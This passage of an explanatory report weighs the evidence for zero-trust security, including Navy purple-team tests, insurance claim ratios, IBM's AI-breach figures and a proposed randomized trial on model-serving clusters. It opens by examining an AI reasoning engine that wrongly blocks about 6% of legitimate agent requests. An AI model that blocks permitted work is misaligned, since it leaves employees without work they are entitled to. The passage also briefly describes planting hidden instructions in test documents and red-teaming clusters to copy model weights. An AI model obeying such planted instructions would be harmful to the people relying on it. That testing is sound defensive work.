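Fixed rules don't prevent the opposite mistake, in which the engine blocks legitimate work. Roy and colleagues' system wrongly blocked 5 of 80 requests, or 6.25%. If an agent needs 20 approvals to finish a task and errors are independent, that rate gives a 72% chance of at least one wrongful block. A rate of 0.1% would cut the chance to 2%, but a company whose agents take a million actions a day would still have 1,000 wrongful interruptions. Employees who see many needless challenges may start approving them without reading. In Beyond Zero, a failed challenge can also lead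 to containment, so a false alarm could lock an employee out.

AEGIS suggests a more cautious approach, in which a language model may help write the rules before the agent starts, a person reviews them, and an ordinary program enforces them. This makes decisions easier to predict and audit, but loses the ability to judge unforeseen situations, which is the main reason to use a reasoning engine.

Before relying on such an engine, a company could have it record its decisions for a month without enforcing them, then count how many legitimate actions it would have blocked. Google gave devices a similar 30-day trial before moving them to BeyondCorp. Real attacks may be too rare to appear in a month's records, so the company would also have to plant hidden instructions in test documents and try each one many times.

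## The US Navy's Flank Speed tests and other measures of zero trust

Google has published no measurements of Beyond Zero. Few organisations have let testers attack a zero-trust system and then reported the result, but the US Navy did so twice with Flank Speed, its cloud office system. Flank Speed combines Microsoft 365 with Microsoft's Azure cloud for unclassified work and had more than 560,000 users, according to the Department of the Navy. The Navy launched it in 2021 as a new system instead of modernising the old one. Flank Speed is not an AI deployment, but it depends on the same kinds of logins, permissions and monitoring.

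### The Defense Department's 152 activities

The US Defense Department's chief information officer divides zero trust into 45 capabilities and 152 activities. Every part of the department has to complete the 91 "Target" activities by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. The other 61 are "Advanced", with a deadline of 2032, according to a Microsoft guide. Microsoft counts 92 Target and 60 Advanced activities, so it seems to place one activity at a different level.

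The DoD CIO's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* covers seven areas: users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation, and monitoring. Its first entry is an inventory of users. An organisation has to identify its ordinary users, privileged users, and the applications that manage their own accounts, and it may do this by hand.

Other controls depend on an inventory, although the inventory itself does not stop an intruder. In a later version of the list, the DoD CIO expects systems to refuse anyone not on the inventory. The inventory counts as much as any other activity in a total such as 151 out of 152, so readers cannot tell from the total how serious the missing activity is.

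### How the purple teams worked

In a purple-team test, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together. According to a leaflet by the 16th Air Force, the US Air Force's cyber command, the two teams in a zero-trust assessment stay in constant contact, fix each problem together and immediately repeat the attack to confirm that the fix works.

This is a good way to improve a system, since SAP's first repair failed because nobody had tried hard enough to get around it. It is a less reliable way to measure one. If the Navy's testers followed the same practice, an activity could fail, pass after a repair, and appear in the final count as a pass. Defenders are also more likely to notice attackers they are talking to.

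The first Flank Speed test, in summer 2023, covered the 91 Target activities. The second, in spring 2024, covered all 152. It took two months to prepare and a month to carry out. The participants included Navy cyber defence units, two Army testing organisations, the research non-profit MITRE, and Microsoft. They combined attacks with demonstrations of the service, so they may not have tested every activity by attacking it.

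### What the Navy published

Flank Speed met all 91 Target activities and 60 of the 61 Advanced ones, a total of 151. The Department of the Navy does not say which activity Flank Speed missed, how many attacks the testers tried, how far any attack got, how long the defenders took to notice, or how many problems the teams repaired during the test.

Microsoft's account adds that Navy staff trained for six months beforehand and then detected and mitigated every attack vector the testers presented. "Detected and mitigated" could describe an attack blocked at the login page or one stopped after the intruder had copied a thousand files. Microsoft also supplied the software and took part in the test, so it was helping to assess its own product.

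The Defense Department's chief zero trust officer, Randy Resnick, concluded that zero-trust defences "work very effectively", but his office sponsored the tests and is responsible for getting the rest of the department to adopt zero trust. The tests are decent evidence that a large organisation can put nearly all the controls in place, and that trained staff can use them against skilled attackers. They don't show how much the controls helped, because the same attackers didn't also spend a month on the Navy's previous system.

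Two later accounts repeat the result but do not describe a new round of attacks. In 2025, according to MeriTalk, a Navy official still gave the total as 151 and said that auditing would continue until the end of that fiscal year. A more recent GovCIO Media article also gives 151 and puts the number of users at more than 470,000.

### Inspections of other agencies

The rest of the Defense Department was far behind. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) reported in February that the department was 14% of the way to its 2027 goal. Flank Speed's result is therefore weak evidence about a typical military network, especially an old one.

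Inspectors have mostly examined zero-trust plans. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) checked 11 of 45 plans from different parts of the department and found that seven contained everything the law required. According to DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025), some officials said they first had to find out what equipment they owned. The department had not finished its policies for weapon systems or for operational technology, which includes the systems that run equipment. GAO (2025) reviewed 24 of the department's business computing programmes and found that four had no plan for zero trust.

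Civilian agencies have similar gaps. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (November 2026) examined the plans of 22 agencies and found that only five fully addressed the guidance it selected. At least four departments, including Energy and Education, had not fully identified who and what uses their systems, a task similar to the first activity on the Defense Department's list.

The research company Gartner (2024) had predicted that 75% of federal agencies would fail to implement zero-trust policies through 2026. GAO's 17 out of 22 agencies comes to 77%, but the match is partly luck, because GAO assessed what agencies had written down, not what they had installed. An agency's controls may be much better or worse than its plan.

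By late 2026 the military deadline was close and some basic parts were missing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that in November the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its department-wide identity system. The agency called this system the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design. Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that the agency's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, warned that giving a military command a complex zero-trust system without training its staff would not work.

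### The reported breach of Cloud One

In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported an intrusion into Cloud One, which has a zero-trust architecture, that could put a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. According to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), contractors reportedly discovered the breach while repairing a vulnerability. One source said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that manages everything else.

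The Defense Department has not confirmed the breach, and an investigation is reportedly under way. If the source is right, the intruders reached the part of the platform where a check matters most. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether other checks limited what they could take, so it is too early to judge how well the design worked.

John Kindervag, who named zero trust in 2010 and now works for the security company Illumio, told Bernstein that when a system calling itself zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not referring specifically to Cloud One. His remark may be good advice for an engineer looking for the cause of a breach, but it makes zero trust impossible to test, because every breach would be blamed on how somebody applied zero trust.

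### Insurance claims and security controls

Insurers have something the Navy's test lacked, which is a record of what happened to organisations with and without a control. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* then calculates a ratio for each control:

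Ratio = share with an incident among organisations without the control ÷ share with an incident among organisations that have it

A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control had incidents twice as often.

| Control | Organisations that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce settings and restore them | 96% | 5.58 |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
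| Security team with alerts for unauthorised access | 88% | 2.19 |
| Repair of high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Second proof of identity for remote logins, administrators and critical data | Not published | 1.44 |
| Second proof of identity for administrators, taken alone | Not published | 0.85 |

Marsh McLennan did not ask about zero trust as a whole. The closest controls are the limits on administrator rights, a form of least privilege, and the requirement for a second proof of identity. The control with the largest ratio is similar to configuration scanning, except that the tool also restores the approved settings.

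That ratio of 5.58 is probably the least reliable number in the table because only 4% of organisations lacked the control. If 1,000 organisations had answered and 2% of the 960 with the control had had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that about 11% of the other 40 had one, or four to five organisations. Two fewer incidents among those 40 would lower the ratio to about 3. The ratio for administrator rights has a firmer basis because 35% of organisations had that control and 65% did not.

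Taken literally, the 0.85 means that organisations that required a second proof of identity from administrators were more likely to have an incident. Marsh McLennan concludes that this control has no discernible effect on its own. A likelier explanation is that the organisations differed in other ways. Large companies and frequent targets have more reason to protect their administrators' accounts, and they also have more incidents.

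The same problem can make a control look more effective than it is. A company with a large security budget will often have automated configuration, fast patching and limited administrator rights together. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately, so the effect it measured for one control includes some of the effect of the others.

Marsh's 2025 update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals prepare staff to respond once an intruder is inside, so they should have little effect on whether one gets in. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better security in general, but well-run organisations may be more likely both to rehearse and to avoid breaches.

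The update also links phishing-resistant logins to a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other multi-factor logins. Each additional 25% of computers with attack-detection software is associated with a further 10% decrease. These effects are much smaller than the 2023 ratios, although the two sets of numbers come from different comparisons.

An older Marsh McLennan study used BitSight's security ratings of 365,000 organisations instead of questionnaires and found that weaknesses in 13 areas were associated with more incidents, according to Intelligent Insurer. These ratings do not rely on self-reporting, but they can just as easily reflect a bigger security budget.

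### Zscaler's estimate of 31%

The most direct figure on zero trust comes from Zscaler, which sells zero-trust products. It paid Marsh McLennan to do a keyword search of descriptions of hundreds of thousands of incidents from 2017 to 2023. One set of keywords identified attacks that zero trust would be expected to prevent or limit, and another identified attacks that it would not. Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025) concludes that wide adoption could reduce the number of insured losses by "up to 31%".

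The researchers used a strict and a generous set of keywords, and the generous set classified 31% of incidents as preventable by zero trust. The white paper does not give the strict result. Another 23% of incidents were not preventable by zero trust, and the descriptions of the remaining 46% were too vague to classify. If the vague cases resembled the others, the generous share would be 57%, so 31% is not an upper limit.

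More importantly, the researchers assumed the effect they were supposed to measure. They counted an incident as preventable if its description contained words associated with attacks that zero trust is expected to stop. They did not compare companies with and without zero trust. The white paper nevertheless states that organisations with properly implemented zero trust tend to have fewer incidents, which this method cannot show.

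Zscaler's advertised savings rest on the same assumption. Its white paper *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims* (2025) multiplies 31% by an estimated $1.5 trillion in yearly losses worldwide to get $465 billion. Applying one average to all losses ignores differences between companies. The paper reports that up to 60% of incidents at the very largest companies were preventable in 2023, compared with a negligible share at companies with revenue below $50 million. It also says the estimate assumes proper security practices elsewhere, so some of the benefit may come from those practices.

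### IBM's numbers on AI access controls

IBM's yearly reports on the cost of data breaches are the only large source here with figures on AI systems. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations in 16 countries that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of these organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

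The 92% means little until one knows how many other organisations also lacked such controls. IBM says that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If both figures come from the same question and the same 602 organisations, a rough comparison is possible:

- With controls: about 241 organisations, of which 10 had an AI-related breach (4%)
- Without controls: about 361 organisations, of which 111 had one (31%)

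Access controls may well explain part of this large difference. But an organisation that had just suffered an attack on its AI would readily say it lacked proper controls, while one that had not might overrate weak ones. Companies also differ in how much they use AI, and one that hardly uses it has little for an intruder to attack. The study also included only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach.

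In 2025 the figure was 97%, according to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). The drop to 92% could easily be chance rather than progress, because the 97% is a share of only about 78 organisations. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that 13% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 study had an AI-related breach.

The report is more useful on how attackers got in. In about one in five affected companies, the entry point was a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026). Similar faults appeared in the Ollama, Ray and DeepSeek cases. IBM sells security products for AI data and access, so it has an interest in such findings, though that does not make them wrong.

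### Laboratory tests and simulations

Unlike insurers, laboratory researchers can run the same attack with and without a control. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) tests NetZone, a system that controls access for each running program instead of each machine. The researchers set up three virtual machines. An ordinary firewall let one user, Alice, reach a server and blocked another, Bob, but Bob could get around it by first breaking into Alice's machine.

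The researchers tried seven attacks this way, including malware and the theft of data over email and other channels. With NetZone, none of them moved any data, and ordinary traffic kept 99.9% of its speed. This is clear evidence that NetZone caused the difference, but the test was very small. Even if the seven attacks were a random sample of real ones, NetZone's true rate of blocking attacks could be as low as 65%. A company would also have to write correct access rules for thousands of machines.

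Simulations can cover larger networks, but their results depend on the numbers researchers put in. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) scores how easily ransomware could spread under different access rules. It multiplies the chances of success at each step along a route, then combines the routes. If an intruder needs two steps to reach the stored model weights and has a 50% chance at each, one route succeeds 25% of the time. Two such routes, if independent, raise the intruder's chance to 44%, and closing one lowers it back to 25%.

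A security team can use such a score to decide which connection to close first. The score is not evidence that breaches will fall by the same amount, because nobody knows whether the real chance at each step is 50% or 5%. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses data from real attacks to simulate how cost and staffing problems affect zero trust in smaller businesses, but its results still come from a model.

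*Zero Trust Implementation in the Emerging Technologies Era* (2024), an academic survey, presents several ways an organisation can measure its own zero-trust system. One is to calculate the share of logged events that security software can link to each other. This shows how well the monitoring works, which is easier to measure than the number of intruders stopped.

### Different meanings and missing breaches

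Studies of zero trust are also hard to combine because they measure different things. The Defense Department lists 152 activities for ordinary computing and a separate 105 for operational technology, according to DefenseScoop. NIST has seven tenets, and Zscaler sells a zero trust product. A manager who answers "yes" to a survey question about zero trust may have any of these in mind, or may mean only that the login page has been improved.

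Few organisations apply zero trust everywhere. In a 2024 Gartner survey, 303 security leaders typically estimated that zero trust covered half or less of their organisation's systems and reduced its overall risk by a quarter or less. Partial coverage makes any effect harder to detect. If zero trust halves breaches in the half of a company's systems that it covers, and breaches would otherwise be spread evenly, the company will have only 25% fewer breaches overall.

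Outsiders also learn about only some breaches. A Defense Department official told Bernstein that the reporting on Cloud One relied on leaked information that "shouldn't have gone out". Gartner expected agencies to limit what they publish about their zero-trust progress, since the details could show attackers where defences are weak.

Better monitoring can make a safer organisation look worse. Suppose one company has ten intrusions and notices four. Another company adopts zero trust and has only six intrusions, but notices five of them because it logs every request. The second company is safer, but it would appear less safe in a study based on reported breaches.

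### A trial for AI deployments

None of these studies isolates the effect of zero trust on AI deployments. IBM's figures concern AI but cannot separate the effect of access controls from that of other differences between companies. The Navy's test and the laboratory test did not involve model servers.

A large cloud company could run a suitable trial. Suppose it has 84 separate clusters that run models for different teams. It randomly chooses 42 to receive workload identities, an access check on every internal call and limits on outgoing traffic. The other 42 keep their current controls and receive the new ones six months later. All 84 get the same software updates and logging, so those cannot explain a difference between the groups. The company has to assign whole clusters because teams that share a cluster would also share some of the protection.

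Authorised testers then start from the same place in every cluster, such as a notebook that an intruder has taken over. They have two days to copy a dummy weights file or read an invented customer's record. The company records how often they succeed, how long they take and whether anyone notices. A system that refuses every request would pass the security test, so the company must also count the legitimate requests that the new checks block and the hours staff spend on them.

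If the testers succeed in 60% of the ordinary clusters and 30% of the protected ones, a trial with 42 clusters in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial counted real breaches instead, and zero trust halved a yearly breach rate of 2%, the company would need to follow about 2,300 deployments in each group for a year.

The results would apply most directly to the attacks the testers tried and to companies with the staff to run the controls properly. A later round could remove one control at a time from some clusters. The insurance company in the earlier examples could then learn whether to spend first on workload identities or on limiting outgoing traffic.
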